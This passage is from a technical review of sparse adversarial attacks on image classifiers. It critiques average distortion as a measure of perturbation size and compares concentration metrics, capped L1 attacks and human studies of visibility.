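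Matching the pixel limits would have made the comparison fairer. On the Kaggle images, allowing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on the All Convolutional Network from 68.71% to 86.53%. A 30-pixel version might have come close to LSA's success rate. Its average distortion could then have been compared with LSA's on the images where both attacks succeeded.

### What papers on sparse attacks report now

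Recent comparisons mostly report how many pixels an attack changes and how often it succeeds. Three papers from November 2026 use different versions of these numbers:

| Paper | Pixels | Success | Computing effort | Size of the colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Fixed limit per image | Share of images still correctly classified | Forward passes and running time | No limit; absent from the main results |
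| Song and Jung | Average share, and a limit per image | Success on models the attacker can't access | No queries to those models | Limit of 10 levels per channel |
| *RLGPA* | Median share, and curves | Success at each level of sparsity | Queries at each level of sparsity | Not plotted in the main comparison |

None of the three papers uses average distortion to rank attacks in its main results. In the first paper, GRS sets every channel of a newly chosen pixel to 0 or 255, as Sparse-RS does, so its average distortion would be high. In Song and Jung's tests, the 10-level setting caps the average at 10 levels for any attack that follows it. In both cases, the average would mainly reflect the rules of the experiment.

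Older attacks still used as baselines follow similar conventions. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* runs Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS with a fixed pixel limit and evaluates σ-zero's results at the same limit. *RLGPA* includes σ-zero only as a reference curve for sparsity and excludes it from claims about query efficiency. BruSLeAttack (2024) also works within a pixel limit. According to Song and Jung, it takes replacement pixels from a synthetic image, so the colours of those pixels depend partly on that image.

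Average distortion is more useful for attacks that try to keep colour changes small, such as the five-pixel attack. For these, a paper could give the success rate at a fixed pixel limit and query budget, a curve of success rate against distortion, and the average distortion over images on which every compared attack succeeds. If researchers published the altered images as well as the success rates, others could calculate all of these later and also check the largest single change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* limits that change directly to test how much success an attack keeps when the limit is lowered.

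## Checking how the change is spread over the pixels

Two five-pixel perturbations can have the same average distortion even if one spreads the change evenly and the other puts nearly all of it in one pixel. Suppose the first changes every channel of all five pixels by 20.44 levels, the average that Su and colleagues report for the All Convolutional Network. The second changes every channel of one pixel by 94.2 levels and every channel of the other four by 2 levels. Both changes add up to 306.6 levels over 15 channel values, so both average 20.44.

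### Three measures of concentration

Three further numbers separate these perturbations, and anyone who has the original and altered images can compute them:

- Peak change is another name for the L-infinity norm, the largest single change.
- Effective support is L1² / L2², the squared sum of the absolute changes divided by the sum of their squares.
- The top share is the sum of the largest absolute changes, for example the largest three, divided by L1.

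| Measure | Even change | Uneven change |
|---|---|---|
| Average distortion (levels) | 20.44 | 20.44 |
| L1 (levels) | 306.6 | 306.6 |
| Peak change (levels) | 20.44 | 94.2 |
| Effective support (channel values) | 15 | 3.5 |
| Share held by the three largest values | 20% | 92% |

Effective support counts changed values but gives little weight to tiny changes. If n values all change by the same amount a, L1 is na and the sum of squares is na², so the effective support is n. For the uneven perturbation, it is 306.6² / (3 × 94.2² + 12 × 2²), or about 3.5. This perturbation changes fifteen values but is nearly as concentrated as one that changes three values equally.

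This makes effective support much harder to skew than the average. In the earlier example, a one-level change to a second pixel cuts the average distortion from 123 to 61.7 levels, but it raises effective support only from 3 to 3.02 and leaves the peak change at 123.

Effective support stays the same when every change doubles, so it has to be reported with the average or the peak to show how large the changes are. None of these measures depends on where the pixels are, so five neighbouring pixels and five scattered ones can give identical results.

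A reported average of 20.44 levels over five pixels is consistent with a peak change anywhere from 20.44 to 255 levels and an effective support from about 1.4 to 15.

The cut-off for the top share should suit the number of values the attack can change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, by Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, uses the largest 1% and 5% of all channel values in the image. In a CIFAR-10 image, 1% is 31 values. A five-pixel attack changes at most 15, so its top-1% share is always 100%. For such attacks, the share of a small fixed number of values, such as the three largest, is more informative.

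### Capping the change to any one value

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat used these measures to test whether attacks with an L1 budget need large changes to individual values. They kept the budget fixed and reran three attacks with the change to any one channel value capped at 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 levels. All three attacks use the classifier's gradients. APGD-L1 and SLIDE are designed to fool the classifier within a fixed L1 budget, while FMN-L1 is designed to find the smallest L1 change that fools it.

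The researchers ran each attack on six ordinary classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, for a total of 18 settings. The main budget was 1,020 levels for the small CIFAR images and 5,100 for ImageNet. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

In all 18 settings, that cap was 32 levels or less, and the median was 8. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. The peak change fell by a median of 80%, and effective support rose by a median of 177%. Some of the individual results were:

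| Images and classifier | Attack | Chosen cap (levels) | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in peak change | Rise in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% | 146% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SLIDE | 32 | 89.3% | 88.1% | 48% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | APGD-L1 | 2 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% | 1,032% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | 743% |
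| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | SLIDE | 8 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 74% | 60% |

The selection rule guarantees at least 95% in every setting, so how tight the caps could be is more informative than the 97% figure. The median cap stays at 8 levels if the attack has to keep only 90% of its success, but loosens to 32 levels if it has to keep 99%.

When the researchers doubled the budget, the chosen cap became tighter in ten settings and stayed the same in eight. They suggest that a larger budget gives an attack more room to spread the change, but they did not test this explanation.

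The percentages also depend on how good the uncapped attack is. On the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels and 67.25% with a cap of 4. Any perturbation that obeys a cap is also allowed without one, so the uncapped attack did worse only because its search missed perturbations that would have worked. By the study's rule, which compares capped attacks with the uncapped one, the 4-level cap keeps 106% of the attack's success, but it keeps only 85% of the best result on the same classifier.

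Such gaps narrow when the attacks are run for longer. On 700 ImageNet images and another classifier, ResNet-50, the advantage of a 64-level cap over no cap fell from 4 percentage points after one run of APGD-L1 to 2 points after five. A separate test on CIFAR-10 also ran the attacks for longer, with five restarts of APGD-L1 instead of one and 500 steps of FMN-L1 instead of 100. At the caps already chosen, these stronger attacks still kept about 96% of their uncapped success.

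Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat note that their success rates are for particular attacks with limited computing, not the worst that any attacker could do, and that no single cap suits every attack and classifier. They add that SLIDE's capped and uncapped runs enforce the budget differently, so the cap may not be the only cause of the difference between them. Two perceptual scores fell at the chosen caps on ImageNet, but they do not treat this as evidence about what people can see.

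### The same total, spread differently

A capped perturbation might have a lower peak only because it uses less of the budget. To rule this out, the researchers took each successful capped perturbation, measured its L1, and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with exactly that L1 as its budget. The medians were:

| Images and attack | Peak, uncapped (levels) | Peak, capped (levels) | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
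|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 78 | 16 | 37 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 73 | 32 | 38 | 55 |
| ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 117 | 4 | 215 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 39 | 8 | 502 | 981 |

The total change is the same in each pair, but the capped attack spreads it over more values. On ImageNet, the capped APGD-L1 perturbations have about a thirtieth of the peak change and eight times the effective support of the uncapped ones. The uncapped reruns succeeded on 97% to nearly 100% of these images, so both kinds of perturbation usually work. When an attack produces a concentrated perturbation, this therefore doesn't show that the classifier could only be fooled that way.

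The top share separated the pairs less clearly. For APGD-L1 on ImageNet, the largest 1% of values accounted for 97% of the change without a cap and 85% with one. The largest 5% accounted for practically all of it in both cases.

### Capping during the search and clipping afterwards

A cap works much better if the attack applies it throughout the search. After each step, the capped attacks replace the perturbation with the nearest one that satisfies both the cap and the budget. If the total is too large, this projection shrinks every change by the same number of levels, sets changes smaller than that number to zero, and lowers any still above the cap to the cap. The number is the one that makes the total equal the budget.

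Suppose a step proposes changes of 100, 40, 30 and 10 levels, and the budget is 90. The results are:

| Method | Resulting changes (levels) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.3, 13.3, 3.3, 0 | 90 |
| Cap of 50 during the search | 50, 25, 15, 0 | 90 |
| Clipping the uncapped result to 50 | 50, 13.3, 3.3, 0 | 66.7 |

When the search enforces the cap, the 23.3 levels that the first value loses go to the second and third. Clipping after the search discards these levels instead. The search can also adapt to the cap by taking further steps after each projection.

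Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat compared both methods on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16 levels. APGD-L1 succeeded on 92.2% of them when the cap applied during the search, but on only 46.7% when the researchers clipped its finished perturbations. For FMN-L1, the rates were 91.9% and 3.8%. Clipping probably affects FMN-L1 more because it searches for the smallest change that works, so even a small reduction can make the attack fail. If a perturbation fails after clipping, a researcher therefore can't conclude that the attack needed its large changes.

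### Mixed results on adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a classifier's training data so that it learns to resist them. The researchers tested four such classifiers with APGD-L1 and SLIDE, and the chosen caps were usually looser than on ordinary classifiers:

| Classifier | APGD-L1 cap (levels) | SLIDE cap (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 | 64 |
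| CIFAR-10, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | none | 64 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks | none | 4 |

"None" means that the attack lost more than 5% of its success under every tested cap. Training against L-infinity attacks should make this result more likely, because it teaches classifiers to resist small changes spread over the whole image. It doesn't guarantee the result, though, since SLIDE kept all of its success on the ImageNet classifier with a cap of just 4 levels.

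These attacks also rarely succeed. On the classifier trained against L1 attacks, APGD-L1 fooled 8.65% of the images without a cap and 8.35% with a cap of 32 levels. The percentages of retained success are therefore based on a small group of unusually vulnerable images.

### Fewer pixels or smaller changes

The capped attacks could spread their change because they had no pixel limit. A five-pixel attack can change at most 15 values, so a cap of 16 levels per value would limit its total change to 240 levels, less than the 306.6 in the examples above. It would need at least seven pixels to reach that total under the cap.

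Attacks that minimise the number of pixels show how this exchange works in practice. *GreedyFool* adds pixels, guided by the gradient, until the label changes. It then tries to remove them again one by one, starting with the pixel that changed least. Its authors ran it on ImageNet with different limits on the change to each value, and it succeeded on every image:

| Limit per value (levels) | Median pixels changed | L2 (0 to 1 scale) | Highest possible average distortion (levels) |
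|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 2.66 | 75 |
| 100 | 41 | not given | 100 |
| 10 | 222.5 | 0.51 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 472 | 0.36 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | 0.28 | 1.2 |

The last column is not from the paper. It applies the rule that the average distortion over k pixels can't exceed L2 / √(3k) to an image with the listed values. Where the paper gives no L2, the limit is the only bound.

From the first row to the last, the number of pixels rises by a factor of about 40, while the highest possible average distortion falls by a factor of about 60. The first setting therefore changes the image least when judged by pixel count, but the last does when judged by average distortion. Neither ranking measures the strength of the attack, which succeeds every time.

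On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 100 levels, GreedyFool fooled the classifier on 42.0% of the images using at most five pixels, and on 67.1% using at most ten. With a limit of 10 levels, it needed 30 pixels to reach 42.3% and 60 pixels to reach 67.7%. Cutting the allowed change to a tenth therefore took about six times as many pixels for similar success rates. Another attack on the same classifier might use its pixels better or worse, so this ratio could differ.

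### Why one limit may not be enough

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argue that tests of a classifier should use two separate attacks, one with a limit on L0 and one with a limit on L-infinity, because a limit on L1 or L2 alone does not determine how the change is spread over the pixels.

As a counter-example, they show an image that becomes unrecognisable after a change with an L2 of 356 levels. They compare this with 765 levels, which they give as the largest L2 that a one-pixel attack can produce. But 765 is the largest L1 (3 × 255), and the largest L2 is √3 × 255, or about 442. The example still works because 356 is below 442, so a one-pixel change can have a larger L2 and leave the rest of the image intact.

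Their experiments give a stronger reason to use both tests. They attacked 100 random CIFAR-10 images per classifier, first changing up to ten pixels by any amount and then changing any number of pixels by up to 10 levels:

| Classifier | Success with ten pixels | Success with 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 85% | 83% |
| CapsNet | 57% | 97% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 86% | 57% |

CapsNet looks much more robust than the adversarially trained ResNet in the first test and much less robust in the second. Each rate is based on 100 images and has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so the differences of 29 and 40 points are too large to be due to chance. Even on the ordinary ResNet, where the two rates are almost equal, about 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of the two attacks.

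Kotyan and Vargas also report that their L-infinity attack needs only about 12% as much perturbation as the one-pixel attack for similar results, but that comparison depends on the norm. On the classifier WideResNet, the L-infinity attack limited to one level had an average L2 of 39.24 levels, 22% of the one-pixel attack's 181. The order reverses under L1, which measures the total change. The L-infinity attack changes no value by more than one level, so an L2 of 39.24 requires a total change of at least 39.24², or 1,540 levels. A one-pixel change with an L2 of 181 totals at most 314.

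Two separate tests still leave out attacks that change a moderate number of pixels by a moderate amount. The capped L1 attacks cover some of these by limiting both the total change and the peak. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), by Shirian and Vadaei, combines a limit on the total with caps that vary between channel values. The limit allows an average change of 4 levels over the whole image, and the caps average 12 levels. An attack that uses the full total must change more than a quarter of all channel values, which makes it dense. The method concentrates the change on the values that matter most to the classifier. On all three datasets tested, this worked better than distributing the change at random.

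All of these limits treat the image as a list of numbers. Kotyan and Vargas (2022) acknowledge in the journal version of their paper that their method leaves out attacks that rotate or shift the image.

### Limits that follow the image

A change of 10 levels may be invisible in grass but stand out against a clear sky. Croce and Hein therefore object to capping the change at the same value everywhere. In their examples, perturbations with a uniform cap of about 25 levels on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet were still visible, especially on plain backgrounds. They propose limiting the change to each channel value according to how much the image varies around it.

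For one channel of a colour image, with values on the 0 to 1 scale, the limit works as follows:

1. Take the value and its left and right neighbours, and compute the standard deviation of the three.
2. Do the same with the neighbours above and below.
3. Take the smaller of the two standard deviations, and then its square root. Call the result σ.
4. Allow the value x to change by at most κσx, where κ is a constant that sets the overall strength. Croce and Hein use κ = 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

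For a channel value of 100 levels, this gives:

| Surroundings | Left and right neighbours | Neighbours above and below | Largest allowed change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 60 and 140 | 80 and 120 | 10.1 |
| Nearly uniform area | 99 and 101 | 99 and 101 | 2.3 |
| Vertical edge | 20 and 180 | 100 and 100 | 0 |

Taking the smaller standard deviation protects horizontal and vertical edges, where a changed pixel would break a clean line. The square root makes the limits less extreme. The variation in the first row is 20 times that in the second, but the allowed change is only 4.5 times as large. The limit also grows with brightness, so a black value can't change.

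The attack has to scale a pixel's three channels using one common factor between −κ and κ. This mostly makes the pixel lighter or darker instead of giving it a new colour. For greyscale images, the allowed change is κσ, without the multiplication by x.

Under these limits, the attacker has to change more pixels. In one CIFAR-10 example, the unrestricted attack changed about 2 pixels (0.2%), the attack with a uniform cap about 12 (1.2%), and the attack with local limits about 81 (7.9%). Croce and Hein describe the changes made under local limits as imperceptible, but they base this on their own inspection of examples, not on a test with viewers.

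The limits also make attacks less successful. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 88.4% accurate before any attack. Croce and Hein reduced its accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most ten pixels without local limits. With the limits, their best attack could change 100 pixels but reduced accuracy only to 27.6%. Training against the limited attack raised that figure to 62.8%, but the resulting classifier was only 5.6% accurate when the attacker could change ten pixels without the limits. Like the results of Kotyan and Vargas, this shows that a classifier that resists one kind of change may not resist another.

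*GreedyFool* criticises the local limits because they depend only on a pixel's immediate neighbours and not on what the image shows. Its attack instead uses a neural network to learn where changes are hard to detect. With a limit of 10 levels, this guidance made the attack worse by pixel count alone, raising the median number of changed pixels from 161 to 222.5, but it made the altered images harder to detect. A program trained to tell them from originals was right 67.9% of the time instead of 75.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

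Average distortion doesn't account for a pixel's surroundings, so a change of 10 levels counts the same in grass and in sky. A researcher could correct for this by dividing each change by its local limit before averaging. A result above 1 would mean that the typical change exceeds its local limit. But this measure would depend on the assumptions behind the limits, including the choice of κ.

### Sparsity and smoothness between L1 and L2

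The position of the changes also affects smoothness, which is how gradually a perturbation varies from one pixel to the next. Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity and smoothness for attacks with Lp limits, using nine classifiers and four image collections and varying p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. For each combination, they set the attack strength so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value, which let them compare equally effective attacks.

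One of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, is closely related to effective support. For an image with N channel values, it is

Hoyer = (√N − L1 / L2) / (√N − 1),

and L1 / L2 is the square root of the effective support. The measure is 1 if a single value changes and 0 if all values change equally. Their other measure, the Gini index, comes from the study of income inequality and is high when a few values hold most of the change.

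Both measures are designed for perturbations that may cover the whole image, and they barely distinguish between very sparse ones. For the two five-pixel perturbations at the start of this section, the Hoyer measures are 0.95 and 0.98, and the Gini indices are 0.995 and 0.999. The effective supports of 15 and 3.5 make the difference much clearer.

The researchers measured smoothness in three ways. For the first two, they blurred the perturbation or filtered out its fine detail and recorded how much it changed, since a smooth pattern changes little. For the third, they predicted each value from the slope of the pattern around it and recorded the error.

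Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity was highest near p = 1.3, not at p = 1, and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between the two was about 1.3 for convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. For transformers, which relate distant parts of the image to each other, it was usually between 1.4 and 1.5.

The surprising result at p = 1 is partly due to the choice of algorithm. Duhme and colleagues used APGD-L1 at p = 1 and a different attack, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, for every higher value. At p = 1.01, where the limit is almost the same, Auto-Frank-Wolfe gave noticeably sparser perturbations for most classifiers. The search method therefore affects how concentrated a perturbation is, as well as the norm, just as it did when APGD-L1 and SLIDE gave different results under the same caps.

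Duhme and colleagues also found that, after adversarial training, attacks with p close to 1 changed almost every pixel. In the cap study, APGD-L1 often needed large changes to individual values on adversarially trained classifiers. Both findings can be true, because a perturbation can change almost every pixel slightly and a few pixels a great deal. The attacks also differed in strength, since Duhme and colleagues raised the budget until accuracy fell to a third, while the cap study used fixed budgets at which most attacks on these classifiers failed.

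## Testing the average against what people notice

Su and colleagues expect a higher average distortion to make a change more visible, but they did not test this on viewers in the five-pixel paper. They only compared sample images themselves, and judged that the five-pixel changes looked similar to or better than the one-pixel changes. Other researchers have measured what people notice. They mostly use other measures of the size of a change, but readers can often calculate the average distortion from their results.

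### Three questions about visibility

Studies of visibility ask at least three different questions:

1. Can a viewer see a difference when the original is available for comparison?
2. Would a viewer who sees only the altered image suspect that someone had changed it?
3. Does the viewer still name the object correctly?

The answers can differ for the same image. A yellow pixel on a photograph of a black cat is easy to spot when the original is shown beside it. Without the original, a viewer might take the pixel for dust or a camera fault, and almost everyone would still call the animal a cat. Su and colleagues' claim is about whether people perceive the change, so the first two questions test it more directly than the third.

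Researchers sometimes treat an answer to the third question as an answer to the first. One early study altered handwritten digits and concluded that people could not perceive the changes, because they still named the original digits. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 100 such digits to 200 people and asked which other digit the computer had mistaken each one for. Most participants (89%) chose the computer's answer more often than chance would predict. Some may have guessed from the shape of the original digit, but the result suggests that many people could see the changes and still recognize the original digit.

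### Raising a change until people notice it

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a viewer reports seeing. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured it for several kinds of change to three 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat.

Every trial began with the original photograph. The right arrow key increased the change by one step and the left arrow key reduced it. Participants submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. They had to remember the original, but they could step all the way back to see it again.

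In most trials, all the changed values moved by the same number of levels. Values below 128 went up and the others went down, so none could leave the valid range. Participants could raise the change up to 128 levels and give up if they still saw nothing. The researchers varied how many values changed, in which colour channels and where. They also tested the patterns produced by two dense attacks, FGSM and PGD.

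Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online. Each also completed four attention checks, in which a photograph suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 who responded between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

The table shows some of the median results for the cat and the panda. When all three channels changed, the average distortion equals the change per value, and when only red changed, it is a third of that change.

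| Photograph and change | Pixels changed | Change per value when noticed (levels) | Average distortion (levels) | L1 (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red only, scattered | 288 | 62 | 20.7 | 17,856 |
| Cat, red only, around the eyes | 288 | 37 | 12.3 | 10,656 |
| Cat, all channels, small box | 96 | 35 | 35 | 10,080 |
| Cat, all channels, large box | 10,201 | 12 | 12 | 367,236 |
| Panda, red only, scattered | 288 | 57.5 | 19.2 | 16,560 |
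| Panda, all channels, scattered | 96 | 31 | 31 | 8,928 |
| Panda, all channels, large box | 10,201 | 6 | 6 | 183,618 |
| Panda, all channels, whole image | 89,401 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 |

Each row describes a change that a typical participant only just noticed. The average distortion of these changes ranges from 12 to 35 levels on the cat and from 6 to 31 on the panda. If average distortion determined visibility, the averages for each photograph would be about the same.

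The average still varies less here than L1, which varies by a factor of 36 on the cat and 285 on the panda. The average also varies less than the change per value. Dividing by the number of modified pixels therefore removes some of the mismatch between L1 and what people see, but far from all of it.

Changes to a single value contradict the claim more directly. When only the red value of one pixel changed, many participants gave up at 128 levels, an average distortion of 42.7 levels, without seeing any difference. On the panda, a typical participant noticed a change with an average of 6.

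### Location, number and colour

The two red-only changes to the cat show the effect of location. Both alter 288 pixels of the same photograph, but people noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered change only at 62. Sen and colleagues had expected this because people tend to look at eyes. The pixels around the eyes are also closer together, so clustering may account for part of the difference.

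The two boxes on the cat show how the number of changed pixels affects what people notice. The large box has 106 times as many pixels as the small one, and people noticed it at an average change of 12 levels per value, compared with 35 for the small box. A reader who saw only these averages would wrongly expect the small box to be much easier to see.

However, changing more pixels doesn't always make the change easier to notice. In the panda image, people noticed the large box at 6 levels but a change to the whole image only at 9.5. The box has an edge, which a change to the whole image lacks, and Sen and colleagues suggest that the black-and-white fur made that edge stand out.

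The scattered changes to the panda show the effect of colour less clearly, because the number of altered pixels also differs. Both changes alter 288 values, but one alters only red in 288 pixels and the other alters all three channels in 96 pixels. People noticed the red-only change at 57.5 levels and the three-channel change at 31, so they were more sensitive to channels that changed together. Average distortion reverses the order, at 19.2 levels for the red-only change and 31 for the three-channel change, because it counts the unchanged green and blue values as zeros.

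L1 and average distortion can also err in opposite directions. On the panda, people noticed FGSM's pattern at a median L1 of 1,068,581 levels, about 120 times the figure for the 96 scattered pixels. If FGSM changed every pixel, its average distortion was about 4 levels, roughly an eighth of the average for the scattered pixels. The two changes were equally noticeable, so L1 greatly overstates the dense change relative to the sparse one, while average distortion greatly understates it.

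Sen and colleagues also looked for the norm that varied least across people and kinds of change, and found that it was the 3-norm (p = 3). This norm gives more weight to large changes than L1 or L2 but still depends on how many values change. At the point where people noticed each box on the cat, the large box had 36 times the L1 of the small one, 3.5 times the L2 and 1.6 times the 3-norm. They stress that even the 3-norm varied considerably and does not match human judgement.

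### Brightness, texture and colour in vision science

Some of these effects have been familiar to vision scientists for a long time. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) summarise several of them in their paper on *GreedyFool*, which is a different attack from the GreedyFool described in earlier sections. The first is that visibility depends on the brightness of the background. The researchers use a formula from work on video coding, in which B is the highest brightness in the 3 by 3 block around a pixel:

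threshold = 17 × (1 − √(B / 127)) + 3, if B is at most 127

threshold = 3 × (B − 127) / 128 + 3, if B is above 127.

Under this formula, the visibility threshold is 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. A change of 10 levels is therefore invisible on black but more than three times the threshold on mid-grey, even though its average distortion is the same in both places.

The formula is unsuitable for predicting when people will notice a few changed pixels. Its highest threshold is 20 levels, but participants in Sen and colleagues' study needed 31 levels to notice 96 scattered pixels on the panda and 35 to notice the small box on the cat. The formula does not include the size of the changed area.

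Texture matters too, because fine detail hides small changes. To illustrate this, Liu and colleagues changed 3 by 3 blocks of pixels by 100 levels in two parts of a photograph. The blocks are easy to see in a smooth area and hard to find in a textured one.

People are most sensitive to green, less to red and least to blue. A common formula for converting colour to grey gives green a weight of 0.587, red 0.299 and blue 0.114. Changing a single channel by 60 levels produces an average distortion of 20 levels whichever channel it is, but the grey value changes by 35 levels if the channel is green and by only 7 if it is blue.

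### Naming the object after a small change

Sharif and colleagues studied the third question, whether people still name an altered image correctly. In their first experiment, 201 people looked at handwritten digits. One group saw the originals, and another saw digits altered by an attack that tries to change few pixels. A third saw digits that one of the researchers had edited by hand to mislead both people and the classifier, while changing as few pixels as possible.

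The attack changed an average of 4.90% of the pixels in each digit (about 38 pixels), and the hand edits changed 4.48% (about 35). People named 97% of the attacked digits correctly but only 3% of the hand-edited ones. Their average confidence in their wrong answers was 4.19 out of 5.

The researchers ran similar experiments, each with about 100 people, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They gave two sets of altered images the same L2 distance or the same L-infinity limit, but raised a computed similarity score in one set and lowered it in the other.

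| Images and limit | Originals named correctly | Altered to fool the classifier only | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 (0 to 1 scale) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 25.5 levels | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The paper doesn't report average distortion for the digit experiment, which tests only the number of changed pixels. The two sets may well have similar averages, since most pixels in these images are close to black or white and both kinds of edit can switch a pixel from one to the other. If so, average distortion would not separate the sets any better than the number of changed pixels does.

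People can name an image correctly and still notice that it has been changed. For example, they can read a 7 with 38 stray pixels around it and see every one of those pixels. Sharif and colleagues note that they use naming as a stand-in for similarity, and that it would not settle whether an attack is inconspicuous. Their result is stronger evidence that images look different than that they look alike, because two images that people name differently must look different.

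### Comparing L1 rankings with human rankings

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, compared L1's ranking of altered images with people's choices. They showed 20 people ten source images, including traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each source appeared with up to 20 altered versions that a classifier had mislabelled, and participants picked the five closest to the source.

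On average, a participant's five choices differed from the group's by 0.73 choices. The five images with the smallest L1 differed from the group's choices by 1.18 choices. Salamati and colleagues conclude that people agree well with each other and that L1 ranks the images differently.

Still, L1 did much better than chance. Five random picks from the 20 versions would differ from the group's choices by 3.75 on average. L1 recovers most of the human preference, though a typical participant is closer to the group. The gap between 0.73 and 1.18 is uncertain because there were only ten source images and no significance test.

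Average distortion gives the same ranking as L1 when the number of modified pixels is fixed. That number probably was fixed here, because the search settings match those the researchers used elsewhere to darken whole colour channels, which changes nearly every pixel. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about sparse changes, where the location of the modified pixels may matter more.

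### Does the average work for a fixed number of pixels?

A defender of average distortion could reply that many of these comparisons are unfair because they involve different numbers of pixels or different photographs. On this view, averages alone are not enough to compare a box of 96 pixels with one of 10,201, but they can still rank two attacks that change the same number of pixels in the same images.

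We can test this reply with the two red-only changes to the cat photograph, which alter the same number of pixels in the same colour channel. Suppose that one attack changes the scattered pixels by 54 levels and another changes the pixels around the eyes by 45. The average distortions are 18 and 15 levels, so by this measure the first attack should be easier to see. But a typical participant noticed the scattered change at 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37, and so would notice only the second attack, which has the lower average.

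The difference between the two sets of responses is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). It also counts against every other Lp norm. When the number of changed pixels is fixed and each changes by the same amount, every Lp norm depends only on that amount, so none can explain why people noticed one kind of change at 37 levels and the other at 62.

The macaw photograph gives a similar result for dense changes. People noticed a uniform change to the whole photograph at an L2 of about 4,402 levels, or 8.5 levels per value, but noticed PGD's pattern at an L2 of about 1,049. If PGD also changed every pixel, its average distortion was at most 2 levels. People may have noticed PGD's pattern at a lower L2 because an attack's pattern can vary from one pixel to the next, while the uniform change moves most neighbouring values together.

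The reply holds in a narrower form. If two attacks change the same pixels, in the same channels and the same direction, the one with the larger average will usually be easier to see. Averaging over many images may also even out differences in location, if the attacks tend to change pixels in similar places.

The pixels that attacks change aren't randomly placed, however. Su and colleagues found that the pixels altered by the five-pixel attack were concentrated in the middle of the images and rare at the edges. They take this to mean that the attack mostly changes the main object. An attack that mostly changed the background could be less visible at the same average distortion, or more visible if the background were a plain sky.

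The average is therefore most useful for comparing settings of a single attack, such as the two step factors in the five-pixel paper, but even then a small difference may not mean much. The averages for those two settings differed by 4.2 levels on the All Convolutional Network. Moving the changed pixels in the cat image from scattered positions to the eyes lowered the average at which people noticed them by twice that amount.

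### Human studies of sparse attacks

Recent work on sparse attacks has begun to include tests with viewers. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people which altered images they could not tell from the originals. The images came from GreedyPixel, which changes one pixel at a time and keeps the changes that help the attack, and from other attacks, including the sparse attack BruSLeAttack and the dense attack AutoAttack.

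| Attack | Limit per value | Indistinguishable, CIFAR-10 | Indistinguishable, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 4 levels | 32 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel (white-box) | 4 levels | 46 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel (black-box) | none | 4 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| BruSLeAttack | none | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The results support Su and colleagues' claim in one respect. GreedyPixel's changes were nearly always invisible with a limit of 4 levels and usually visible without a limit, so the size of the changes clearly affects whether people notice them when the differences in size are this large.

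The first two rows show where the average fails. GreedyPixel moves all three channels of a changed pixel by the full 4 levels, so its average distortion is about 4, except where clipping reduces it. AutoAttack's average can't exceed 4 either, yet people noticed its changes more often. It changes more pixels than GreedyPixel, and the average doesn't measure how many pixels change.

Changing fewer pixels doesn't always make an attack harder to see. In the paper's examples, BruSLeAttack changed fewer pixels than GreedyPixel, but its changes were easier to see. Wang and colleagues attribute this to where the pixels were, but the two attacks also choose colours differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location. The difference between 0 and 4 images out of 50 on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance, but the difference between 2 and 20 on ImageNet could not.

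In an earlier test, Liu and colleagues had 60 people compare CIFAR-10 images with versions altered by three attacks that change individual pixels. Participants had five seconds to rate each difference from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). They rated the one-pixel attack's changes highest on average in most of the ten image classes. This fits the attack's high average distortion in Su and colleagues' experiments.

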